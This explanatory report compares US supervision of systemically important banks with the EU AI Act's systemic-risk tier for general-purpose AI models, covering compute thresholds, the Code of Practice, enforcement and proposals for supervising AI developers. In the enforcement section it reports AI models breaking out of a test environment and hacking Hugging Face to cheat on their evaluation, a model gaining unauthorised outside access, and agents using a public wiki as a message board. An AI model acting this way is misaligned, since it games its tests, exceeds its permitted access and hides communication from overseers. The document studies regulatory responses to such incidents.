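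The proposed cut in G-SIB surcharges would further reduce the extra capital that systemically important banks must hold. The stress test reforms may also lower capital requirements. The Federal Reserve (2026) presented them as a way to make the tests more transparent and capital requirements less volatile. If a bank's projected loss of capital rises from 3% one year to 5% the next, averaging the two results gives 4%. This gives the bank more time to adjust, but it also lets the bank hold less capital than the latest result alone would require, just when projected losses have risen. Publishing the models makes the results easier to check, but banks could also choose assets for which the models project low losses.

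Changes in supervision attract less attention but may matter as much. Before November 2025, a large bank lost its "well managed" status, and with it some freedom to expand, if the Federal Reserve gave it a deficient grade for capital, liquidity or governance. Now a bank can keep the status with one "deficient-1", the milder failing grade. Campbell (2026) reported in *Large bank ratings improve under revised Fed review system* that about 80% of banks with more than $100 billion in assets were well managed by June 2026, a sharp rise from 2024. The new definition alone could explain much of that rise. In August 2022, seven months before it failed, SVB had a deficient-1 grade for governance and passing grades for capital and liquidity, so it would have counted as well managed under today's definition.

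The FDIC and the Comptroller of the Currency went further in August 2026, telling examiners to focus on material financial risks and limiting how far back supervisors may look, according to *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures* (Sanneh, 2026). Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks* described this as an effort to limit both warnings and enforcement. SVB's history supports part of the case for the change, since its examiners produced many findings about process while its interest-rate risk grew. But those examiners were also too slow to act, which supports the main objection that a higher threshold for criticism could make future examiners even slower.

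The leverage and surcharge changes narrow the gap in capital requirements between the largest banks and the rest. The new examination standards also cover smaller banks, so they lighten oversight without necessarily favouring systemically important ones.

### Whether strictness decays after a crisis

John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia University, argued in 2012 that financial regulation follows a "regulatory sine curve". A crisis makes voters angry enough to overcome the banks' lobbying. Afterwards the public loses interest, but banks still have a lot of money at stake in every detail of the rules, so the rules gradually weaken until the next crisis.

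The American record fits this pattern fairly well. Congress passed Dodd-Frank two years after the 2008 crash, FSOC made its designations within the next five years, and by 2019 the class had fewer firms and looser rules. The 2018 law is particularly good evidence for Coffee's account because Democrats also voted for it, which a change of party in the White House does not explain.

FSOC loosened its guidance in 2019 and tightened it in 2023, and a 2026 proposal would loosen it again. A steady decline in public attention would not produce this pattern. The dates match changes of administration, and the Treasury Secretary's veto gives each president a direct way to influence designations. GE Capital's exit is not an example of weakening oversight either. The company left because it had become smaller, which is how an incentive to shrink is supposed to work.

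The bank failures of 2023 fit the theory less well. In July of that year regulators proposed raising large banks' capital requirements by about 16%. Banks campaigned against the plan. Regulators never adopted it, and within three years they were proposing reductions. Perhaps the crisis was too small to restart the cycle. The deposit guarantees may also have weakened the demand for reform, since depositors who lost nothing had little reason to be angry.

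Democrats take over both houses of Congress in January 2027, while President Trump's appointees continue to run the agencies. Law360's *Blue Congress, Red Regulators* predicts that the change in Congress will reshape financial oversight. If the loosening continues, that would suggest that appointments matter more than legislation, because the agencies can change most capital and supervision rules without a new law.

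The decline has also been partial. Eighteen years after the crash, the largest American banks still face a capital surcharge, take stress tests and write resolution plans, while the non-bank class is empty. One likely reason is that the G-SIB list is updated every year from reported figures, whereas adding a company to FSOC's list requires two separate two-thirds votes of the council and may lead to a lawsuit.

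## How an AI model enters the EU's systemic-risk tier and what its provider must do

The EU's AI Act combines the two methods used to put financial firms in a systemic class, a numerical measure and case-by-case designation. A general-purpose AI model normally enters the class "with systemic risk" because its training used more than a set amount of computation, but the European Commission can also designate a model trained with less. The Act classifies models rather than companies, so a developer can have one model in the class and several outside it. The extra duties fall on the developer, which the Act calls the provider.

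### What the Act means by systemic risk

Under Article 3(65), a systemic risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. Recital 111, one of the explanatory notes at the start of the Act, defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The standard therefore rises as the most advanced models improve, and a model that met it in 2023 may no longer meet it by 2026 without having changed.

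The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, because of either the model's reach or the harm it does. The harm need only be "reasonably foreseeable", so a provider cannot wait for it to occur before acting.

Finally, the risk must be able to spread at scale along the value chain, meaning the companies that build on a model and their customers. For example, a developer might sell access to its model to a software firm whose program uses it to draft discharge letters for 400 hospitals. If the model tends to confuse two drugs, all 400 hospitals have the problem, although the developer has never dealt with any of them. This part of the definition comes closest to contagion between banks.

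It is less clear whether reach alone is enough. Recital 111 treats it as an alternative to high capability, but Article 3(65) ties every systemic risk to high-impact capabilities. The provider of a widely used but less capable model could cite the article, which carries more legal weight than the recital, to argue that its model does not belong in the tier. The Commission could reply that Article 51 expressly lets it designate a model whose "impact" is equivalent to that of the most capable ones.

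### The compute threshold

Article 51 presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training compute exceeds 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Developers can estimate the total for most language models with a simple formula:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the internal numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the word fragments in the training text. For each token, making a prediction takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to adjust each parameter takes about four more operations, for a total of about six per parameter per token.

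A model with 200 billion parameters (2 × 10<sup>11</sup>) and 10 trillion training tokens (10<sup>13</sup>) therefore needs

6 × 2 × 10<sup>11</sup> × 10<sup>13</sup> = 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations,

which is 20% above the threshold. With 8 trillion tokens it would need 9.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> and fall just short.

Recital 111 also counts computation outside the main training run if it is meant to improve the model before release, such as fine-tuning and generating artificial training data. Suppose an existing model of the same size wrote 2 trillion of those 8 trillion tokens. Writing text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so this adds 8 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations and brings the total to 1.04 × 10<sup>25</sup>, which is over the threshold.

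According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, a model that can generate language counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations. The law presumes systemic risk only above a hundred times that amount.

Companies that adapt someone else's model usually stay outside these rules. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, such a company becomes a provider itself only if its changes take more than about a third of the computation used to train the original. For the model with 200 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens, that means more than 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, far more than ordinary fine-tuning needs.

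### Notifying the Commission and contesting the label

Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. The law firm Pinsent Masons explains that the Act assumes training on this scale takes considerable planning, so a developer should be able to tell before the model is finished that it will pass the threshold. The Commission may learn about a model months before any customer does. If a provider fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can designate the model when it finds out.

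A provider can use the notification to argue that its model, "exceptionally", presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The provider has to prove this. It may use evidence of the model's capabilities, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The extra duties still apply while the provider contests the label.

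Suppose the model with 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations performs about as well as the best models did two years ago. Its developer could submit test results showing how far it trails today's best models. This evidence ought to be a strong argument, since the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. The argument would be weaker if the model trailed in general but was unusually good at virology.

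### How the Commission can designate a model

The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from its scientific panel. It appointed the panel's 60 independent experts in June 2026, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The panel can issue an alert if it suspects that a model meets the conditions of Article 51 or poses a concrete risk at EU level, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains.

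Annex XIII lists seven criteria for the Commission to consider. Three cover how the model was built, namely its number of parameters, the size or quality of its training data, and the computation, money, time or energy used in training. Two more cover the kinds of input and output it handles and its results in capability tests. The last two are its reach in the EU market and its number of registered end users. A model is presumed to have a high impact through its reach once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. A successful model could easily pass that figure, but it would not enter the tier automatically, because the Commission still has to weigh the other criteria and decide.

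The criteria on users come closest in the Act to systemic importance as bank regulators understand it. They would let the Commission act because many businesses depend on a model, even if other models are more capable. The Commission's research centre has published a study of the idea, *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025). But an internal Commission document listed further rules on the designation criteria among the items "de-prioritized" for 2026, according to *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026), a report for the regulatory news service MLex. For now, the amount of computation used to train a model matters much more for entry to the tier than the number of people who rely on it.

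A provider can ask the Commission to reassess a designation after six months if it has new reasons, and can ask again six months after a refusal. The Commission must consider the request but need not reassess the designation. FSOC, by contrast, must review every designation at least once a year.

### What providers have to do

Article 53 sets duties for every provider of a general-purpose model, whether or not the model is in the systemic-risk tier. Providers must keep technical documentation ready for the authorities and give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits. They must also adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the model's training material. The Act waives the two documentation duties for open-source models, whose parameters anyone can download and modify, unless they are in the systemic-risk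 tier.

Article 55 adds four duties for providers of models in the tier. It states them in general terms, so the Commission had independent experts write a Code of Practice that describes how to carry them out. The Code, published on 10 July 2025, has chapters on transparency and copyright for all providers, and a Safety and Security chapter for those with models in the tier.

| Duty in Article 55 | Main steps in the Code |
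|---|---|
| Evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses | Test for each serious risk with up-to-date methods, normally with help from independent evaluators |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks | Define levels of risk in advance, decide whether the model's risks are acceptable, and add safeguards if they are not |
| Report serious incidents | Send a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
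| Protect the model and its hardware from attack | Guard unpublished parameters against outside thieves and disloyal staff |

A developer that follows the Safety and Security chapter first writes a framework, a standing policy on how it will assess and control risks. It must finish the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before releasing the model in the EU. It must also consider the four risks that the Code specifies (weapons, loss of control, cyberattack and manipulation) and look for others that its model might create.

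For each risk, the developer then describes levels of dangerous capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. For cyberattacks, a lower level might be finding flaws in ordinary business software, and a higher one breaking into a well-defended network without human help. The developer tests the model against these levels and leaves a safety margin, because tests can miss things. If it finds the risk unacceptable, it must take further steps before going ahead, such as adding safeguards, restricting access, or delaying the release.

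The developer records its results and reasoning in a model report, which it normally has to give the AI Office by the time of release. The AI Office does not have to approve the report before the model is released, so this is not a licensing system. The developer chooses the levels and decides whether the risk is acceptable. A developer racing a competitor could be lenient on both, but it would have to explain its choices in writing to the AI Office, which can compare them with other developers' reports.

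A developer must send its first report of an incident within two days if its model is involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and within five days for a serious security breach, such as the theft of the model's parameters. The deadline is ten days for a death and fifteen for other serious harm to people's health, their rights, property or the environment.

The Code also requires a provider to decide who oversees systemic risk, who owns each risk, who supports and monitors that work, and who independently checks that it is done. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) gives a checklist for this and notes that the requirements reflect good practice in other safety-critical industries. Large banks divide risk management in much the same way, between the staff who take risks, a separate team that monitors them, and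 internal auditors.

### Who signed the Code

Signing the Code is voluntary. By August 2025 about two dozen companies had signed all of it, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. OpenAI has since publicly described how its safety, security and transparency work fits the Code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*).

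A company that does not sign the Code has the same legal duties as one that does, but it must show the Commission that it meets them by "alternative adequate means". The July 2025 guidelines suggest that it compare its measures with the Code's and explain the differences. Under the guidelines, it may also get more requests for information. xAI therefore had to find its own way to show that it met the transparency and copyright rules, and Meta had to do so for all of its duties. According to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler), the AI Office now expects every provider to have signed the Code or to comply in another way. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission has also been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover since August 2026.

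Under Article 55, a provider that signs the Code of Practice can rely on it to demonstrate compliance until a European technical standard exists, but it still has to do what the Code says. Only a European standard would give the provider a formal presumption of conformity.

### How many models are in the tier

Article 52 requires the European Commission to publish a list of the models in the tier and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. The Commission does not appear to have published one by early December 2026. In its questions and answers, *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), it said only that "a handful of companies" were developing such models.

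The number has probably grown a good deal. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass the threshold in the coming months. The number of companies could be much smaller, because a large developer may release several models in a year.

Because there is no list of the models in the tier, hospitals and software firms that build on an AI model may have to take the provider's word for whether that model is included. By contrast, anyone can look up which banks are on the G-SIB list and what surcharge each one faces.

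### Whether computation is a good measure of risk

*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper on how laws should identify the most advanced models, objects that training compute is a proxy for capability, which is only a proxy for risk. More compute does not always make a model more capable, and greater capability does not always make it riskier.

Better training methods weaken the connection between computation and capability. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 14.8 trillion tokens. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, so the formula gives about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a third of the threshold. Using all the parameters would raise the figure to nearly 6 × 10<sup>25</sup>. Yet V3 rivalled the leading American models of its day on many tests. DeepSeek had good reasons to save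 computation that were unrelated to EU law, but a developer that wanted to avoid the tier could use the same technique.

Capability, in turn, is a poor guide to who can use a model or what for. A developer can watch for misuse of a model that it runs on its own computers and cut off an attacker, but it can't do this once it has published the parameters. The amount of training compute is the same in both cases. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh objected that training compute also doesn't indicate whether a model drafts marketing emails or helps to run a power grid.

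Defenders of the threshold mostly accept these points but argue that the alternatives are worse as a starting point. The amount of computation is known in advance, and two developers who calculate it should get roughly the same answer, while they could argue for months over which capability tests to use. A somewhat inaccurate threshold may also do little damage if it only decides which models get a closer look. The provider of a harmless model can contest the label, and the Commission can designate a dangerous model that falls below the threshold.

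This is a good defence of using computation as a first filter, but it is less convincing about how the filter's mistakes get corrected. A developer has a strong reason to contest a label it thinks is wrong, but a model below the threshold enters the tier only if the Commission or its panel notices it and acts, and the Commission has put off clarifying the criteria. Computation is also easy to measure only with access to the developer's records. In an open letter described by Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, three research and advocacy groups pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims such as those about compute use.

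### The pressure to raise the threshold

A fixed threshold also causes problems as the whole industry advances, just as the fixed multipliers in the American G-SIB surcharge do. As computing costs fall, more AI models pass 10<sup>25</sup> operations each year even though they are far from the most advanced. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, criticized a proposed American threshold at the same level for this reason. He put leading models at about 10<sup>27</sup> operations, a hundred times higher, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

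Article 51 of the Act requires the European Commission to change the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission can do so by a delegated act, which needs no new law, although the European Parliament and national governments can object. It has said that it could adjust the number or introduce additional thresholds. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany pressed the Commission to raise the number to ease the burden on local companies. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher who has warned about the dangers of the technology, also supported a revision and a mechanism for rebutting the systemic-risk label.

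The review was among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But in April the Commission still had not committed to a change. The EU amended other parts of the Act in 2026, and the official text as of 27 July kept the threshold at 10<sup>25</sup>. On its page for providers, the Commission describes the threshold as "currently under review".

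If the Commission raised the threshold to 10<sup>26</sup>, the model with 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations would leave the tier unless the Commission found another reason to keep it there. Nothing would change for a developer whose models take 10<sup>27</sup>. Smaller developers would face lighter rules, and the AI Office would have fewer models to watch, so it could pay closer attention to the biggest ones. Congress had a similar aim when it raised the threshold for enhanced bank standards in 2018. That change benefited Silicon Valley Bank, and an efficient but dangerous AI model could escape stricter rules in the same way. The Commission could reduce that danger by adding a capability test when it raises the number, as Recital 111 envisages.

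## How the EU supervises the tier, compared with bank supervision

The duties for new general-purpose AI models have applied since August 2025, but the European Commission's powers to investigate and fine providers did not take effect until 2 August 2026. The Commission supervises providers itself, through its AI Office, so each provider answers to one authority for the whole EU.

### From a question to a recall

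The Commission's powers are in Articles 90 to 93 and Article 101 of the AI Act. Under Article 90, the scientific panel can alert the Commission to a dangerous model, though the Commission decides whether to act. Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and information. If these are not enough to judge whether a provider is complying, Article 92 lets the Commission test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can also test a model in the systemic-risk tier to investigate a danger, for instance after an alert. The provider must give access, which can include the source code.

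Article 93 lets the Commission tell a provider to meet its duties, add safeguards, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can demand safeguards only if its own evaluation has raised a serious and well-founded concern about systemic risk. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that a structured dialogue usually comes first. The provider can offer commitments during this dialogue, and the Commission may then make them binding.

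Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum is

0.03 × €50 billion = €1.5 billion.

The fixed amount of €15 million matters only for providers with a turnover below €500 million. A provider with a turnover of €100 million could be fined 15% of it, so the ceiling is a larger share of turnover for small providers than for large ones. The Reuters report *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* (Dunya News, 2026) gives a maximum of 7%, but that is the Act's ceiling for banned uses of AI.

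The Commission can also fine a provider for giving misleading or incomplete answers or for refusing access to a model, so a developer with adequate safeguards could still be fined heavily for hiding an accident.

Under the Act, a recall is only a request, and the penalty for ignoring it is again a fine of up to 3%. Suppose a fifth of the €50 billion comes from EU customers of a single model. Withdrawing the model would cost the company €10 billion of revenue a year, so it might find it cheaper to refuse and pay €1.5 billion. The Commission could then bring further cases, and few large companies would want to defy it openly, but the recall power still depends partly on companies wanting to stay on good terms with the EU.

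### What the AI Omnibus postponed

The EU amended the Act in 2026 through a law known as the AI Omnibus, which delayed the rules for "high-risk" AI systems. The Act classes a system as high-risk based on what it does, such as screening job applicants. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), most of these rules will now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028.

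The Omnibus did not delay the Commission's powers over general-purpose models, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes in an August alert (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). A company that sells recruitment software got more time to comply, but the developer of the model behind the software did not. The EU thus widened the gap in oversight between the most advanced developers and everyone else by giving other companies relief, without adding to the developers' duties.

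Providers that released a model before 2 August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to make it comply.

### The first four months of enforcement

The AI Office has said it prefers to check compliance through informal "technical compliance dialogues" with providers before using its formal powers. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, describes the office's approach before August as very cooperative.

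The Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described them in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked developers how they stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety advice, and how they monitor a model's use after release. It asked providers with models in the systemic-risk tier extra questions about their Article 55 duties.

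Euractiv reported that more than 30 companies received questions about copyright, but Reuters gave that figure for the questions about safety and security. Chinese companies were among the recipients.

Virkkunen said that some providers received no request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them. A developer important enough to talk to the AI Office regularly could therefore avoid a formal request, at least at first. This could be mild leniency, or those developers could have already answered the questions. The public record does not show which.

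In July OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were trying to cheat on their own evaluation, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). An Anthropic model had also gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office, which judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which cites a Euronews report.

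The scientific panel helped write the questions. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November, the companies had to describe every case in which a model escaped containment. They also had to say whether each escape affected the EU and what they had changed since.

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) calls this an investigation. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have fined any provider or ordered one to change or withdraw a model. That is not surprising after four months, because the Commission must send a provider its preliminary findings and hear the reply before fining it.

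On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told reporters that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases and that providers needed to "get their house in order". By then ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

Regnier also confirmed that OpenAI had reported another incident, in which its agents used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. He would not say when the report arrived. The date matters because Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents without undue delay, and OpenAI's leadership reportedly knew about the wiki weeks before the company publicly confirmed the incident. If the incident counts as serious, a late report would be one of the easier violations to prove.

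### Whether the Act covers accidents in testing

The July incidents may be a poor test of the new powers. The Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and lawyers quoted by Constantin think this puts the escapes outside the Commission's authority. Virkkunen disagrees, and told Reuters that the Act covers a model's whole life cycle.

Each side has some support in the text. The exemption is in an article, and articles outweigh recitals. But a recital on the systemic-risk tier says that providers should manage risks along a model's entire lifecycle, and it would be odd if that excluded the period before anyone knows what the model can do. The exemption is also harder to invoke for a model that the developer is already selling and is still testing.

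If the lawyers are right that the Act does not cover testing before release, it has a serious gap, because a model that escapes during testing can harm outsiders as much as one that escapes after release. A bank could not make the same argument, because its supervisor examines the whole business, including trading strategies never sold to customers.

### Staff and money

The AI Office unit that evaluates advanced models had 36 people when the powers took effect. According to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026), the New York Times put the office's AI safety unit at about 40 people in late September and found that limited staff and budget had hampered enforcement. *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (AI Founders, 2026) reports that eight think tanks have asked the Commission for 160 people by 2030.

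If the tier holds 40 models, a unit of 40 people has one person per model. That person has to read the developer's risk framework and model report, follow up on incidents and perhaps test the model, while the developer may have hundreds of staff working on the model. AI Founders expects the AI Office to act on complaints and tips more than on systematic checks. The Commission has set up channels for these, including one for whistleblowers and one for companies that build on another developer's model.

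Funding is part of the problem. The Federal Reserve charges the largest banks for the cost of supervising them, so its budget for this work does not compete with other public spending. The AI Act as adopted in 2024 has no such charge for model providers. Even a levy of €50 million a year would be only 0.1% of turnover for a company with an annual turnover of €50 billion.

Two members of the European Parliament have criticised the results so far. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post. Axel Voss, a German conservative from the same party as the Commission's president, said that enforcement was below the level he wanted.

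### The two regimes part by part

The table compares the supervision of the largest banks, mainly under American rules, with that of models in the EU tier.

| Feature | Largest banks | Models in the EU tier |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The banking group's size and systemic score | The model's training compute, or a Commission decision |
| Growth with importance | The capital surcharge rises in steps | All providers in the tier have the same four extra duties |
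| Financial buffers | Extra capital and loss-absorbing debt | None |
| Stress tests | A hypothetical recession; the result helps set required capital | Tests for dangerous capabilities; no automatic consequence |
| Wind-down plan | The bank writes one and two agencies review it | None |
| Resident supervisors | Examiners work with the bank all year | None; the AI Office relies on documents, dialogue and requests |
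| Approval before launch | A bank needs a charter to open and permission for large acquisitions | None; the developer normally reports by the time of release |
| Sanctions | Limits on dividends and growth, public orders, fines, closure | Fines, required safeguards, restriction, withdrawal or recall |
| Who tests | The Federal Reserve, using the bank's data | The developer, normally with outside evaluators; the Commission may also test |

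The trigger determines who enters the class and also affects what supervisors can examine. Bank supervisors look at a whole company and can criticise its managers, computer systems or appetite for risk, whereas the AI Office has to connect a problem to a model that the Act covers. Careless laboratory practices across a company could create danger long before anyone can tell which product they affect.

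Article 55 also gives every provider in the tier the same duties, although a model trained with 10<sup>27</sup> operations has used about 80 times as much computation as one trained with 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup>. The Code of Practice adds some gradation by requiring developers to strengthen their safeguards as a model reaches more dangerous levels of capability. But a developer's burden does not automatically grow with the number of hospitals that depend on its model, whereas a bank's surcharge rises with its systemic score.

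### Bank tools that fit a different harm

Some of the gaps in the table make sense because capital absorbs financial losses, while the tier is mainly about other harms. If somebody steals a model's parameters and uses them to attack power stations, another €20 billion of shareholders' money at the developer will not bring back the parameters or stop the attack. For the same reason, the tier has no counterpart to loss-absorbing debt or to the hypothetical recession in a stress test.

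Capital could still help to compensate victims. A developer with little capital can take risks knowing that others would bear most of the losses, as can the shareholders of a thinly capitalised bank. But the developer must compensate victims only if the law makes it liable, and Voss says the EU has neglected AI liability. Other members of Parliament have proposed adding liability rules to the Act.

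A regime concerned only with dangerous capabilities has no reason to require wind-down plans, because bankruptcy doesn't make a developer's model more dangerous as long as someone still guards it. But the Commission can withdraw a model from the market, and its customers then need a replacement even if the developer is solvent. The Act leaves them to find one themselves. Cornelißen advises companies that build on a model to list its availability in the EU as a separate project risk, rehearse a switch to a second provider, and write their software so that they can change models in the settings.

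This is sensible advice for a small software firm, but it is not a continuity plan for a health service. If many customers have not prepared, a withdrawal would do a lot of damage at once, which would give officials a reason to wait. Resolution plans are supposed to limit the harm caused by acting against a bank. A plan for moving customers off a model could limit the harm if the Commission acted against a developer.

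The Act omits other features of bank supervision because lawmakers chose a lighter regime, and these omissions have little to do with the kind of harm involved. Resident examiners could watch how a developer tests its models as easily as they watch how a bank manages its loans, though they might also come to see things as the developer does. The EU could also require approval before release, increase duties with a model's reach, or attach automatic consequences to a failed test.

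The Commission has sanctions other than a recall. When the Federal Reserve capped Wells Fargo's growth, it punished the bank without disturbing existing customers. The Commission's power to restrict a model might allow something similar, such as barring the provider from taking new customers or offering one risky function until it fixes a fault. This would be far less disruptive than a withdrawal, so the Commission could threaten it more credibly.

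### Heavier oversight or self-assessment

The tier's written rules do impose heavier oversight. Its providers have four duties that other model developers don't have, and in August they had to answer more questions. OpenAI and Anthropic then received further requests after problems occurred.

Critics can reply that developers largely assess themselves under this regime. The developer counts its own training compute, defines the levels of dangerous capability, arranges the tests and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Outside evaluators provide some check, but the developer normally chooses them. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a workshop the AI Office held on how qualified and independent these evaluators should be.

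Banks also do much of the work in their own supervision, including writing their own living wills. Bank supervision is more demanding because officials then check that work and can restrict a bank that does not fix a rejected plan. The AI Office has the legal power to do comparable checks under Article 92, but its staff is too small to do many of them. "Self-assessment" is therefore a fair description of how the tier mostly works today, but a less fair one of the law. Regular testing by the Commission would do more to change this than higher fines would.

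It is less clear that the rules are heavier because of systemic importance. Entry to the tier depends mostly on training compute, which does not measure how many people rely on a model. The tier is therefore good evidence that governments regulate developers more heavily when they fear what a model can do, but weaker evidence that they do so because many people depend on it.

Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, comes closer to the logic of the G-SIB list. It regulates online platforms and search engines, and puts extra duties on services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Commission has designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the act. Lena-Maria Böswald, a researcher at the think tank interface, notes that the act deals with risks from the service's design and use but does not regulate how a developer builds or trains the underlying model. Uuk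 reports that she recommends the Commission's teams for the two laws connect their risk assessments, so that those who study what a model can do also consider how many people use it.

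## Proposals to supervise AI developers as systemic banks are supervised

The EU's AI Act requires much less of a developer than banking law requires of a large bank. Several American authors propose narrowing the difference by putting the company itself under continuing supervision. They disagree about which companies to cover, what to require of them and who should supervise them.

### A technology council modelled on FSOC

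*Systemically Important Technology*, a 2023 article in the Texas Law Review, makes the case for supervising technology companies in general this way. It argues that the American debate about large platforms has concentrated on speech, privacy and market power and neglected what would happen if a platform stopped working. A New York Times reporter spent six weeks in 2019 trying to avoid the biggest platforms and found it almost impossible.

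The article proposes a Technology Stability Oversight Council, where federal regulators who deal with technology would meet regularly to look for systemic risks. Regulators would designate "systemically important network institutions" using financial regulators' criteria, such as size, debt, links to other firms and how easily customers could find a substitute. Designated companies would face closer scrutiny.

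Size is an incomplete measure of systemic importance. At the start of 2021, the video-calling company Zoom was far smaller than Google, with about 4,400 employees and annual revenue of $2.65 billion. Yet many schools and offices could hardly have functioned without it during the pandemic. By the same reasoning, a modest AI company whose model most hospitals use might qualify as systemically important before a much larger one that mainly provides entertainment.

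These criteria measure how many people depend on a company, not what an attacker could do with its product. The council would therefore be better at spotting a developer whose failure would hurt its customers than one with a dangerous model, whereas the EU tier has the opposite weakness.

The council might also have the same problems as FSOC, whose list of designated companies is empty. A speaker in Tech Policy Press' *What to Do If the AI Bubble Bursts* doubts that such lists work, since the authorities had to rescue Silicon Valley Bank's depositors even though nobody had listed the bank as systemically important at that level. The article's warning that seemingly small firms can matter a great deal is only a partial answer, since bank regulators knew that too and still missed Silicon Valley Bank.

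### Mehta's institution class and safety buffers

Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, applies bank supervision directly to AI developers. "Macro-prudential" rules deal with risks that build up across a whole industry. For example, a way around one model's safeguards may work on similar models elsewhere before any developer has finished its own review. Mehta would start with the systems developers use internally, because these are often the most capable and the least regulated.

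He proposes a class of "systemically important AI institutions". A developer would belong to it if its failure or compromise would damage the wider AI industry because of its capabilities, its concentration of computing power or its place in other companies' products. A developer's duties would grow with its overall footprint.

Mehta suggests splitting supervision between two parts of the US Commerce Department. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which handles export controls, would receive reports of dangerous capabilities and security breaches. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates advanced models, would do the technical work. Expert groups independent of the developer would then respond by following prewritten plans. Neither agency can currently compel developers to report, so Mehta proposes a voluntary pilot that Congress could later make mandatory.

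The strictness of a developer's safeguards would depend on three measures. The main one estimates how much harm a model could do if it acted against its developer's intentions:

effective compute-at-risk = compute × autonomy × reach

Compute is the number of operations used in training. Autonomy runs from 0, for a model that cannot act by itself, to 1, for a model as autonomous as any in the industry. Reach also runs from 0 to 1, measured relative to the most widely deployed model.

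Mehta works through the example of a research agent that about 400 of a developer's own staff use. It trained on 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. It has broad access to tools but cannot release software by itself, so its autonomy is 0.70. Few people use it, but it writes code that later feeds into the company's products, so its reach is 0.15. The result is

3 × 10<sup>26</sup> × 0.70 × 0.15 = 3.15 × 10<sup>25</sup>.

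However, the developer has disclosed only some of the agent's tools. Evaluators can therefore say only that autonomy lies between 0.55 and 0.85, and they put reach between 0.10 and 0.25. Mehta uses the top of each range:

3 × 10<sup>26</sup> × 0.85 × 0.25 ≈ 6.4 × 10<sup>25</sup>.

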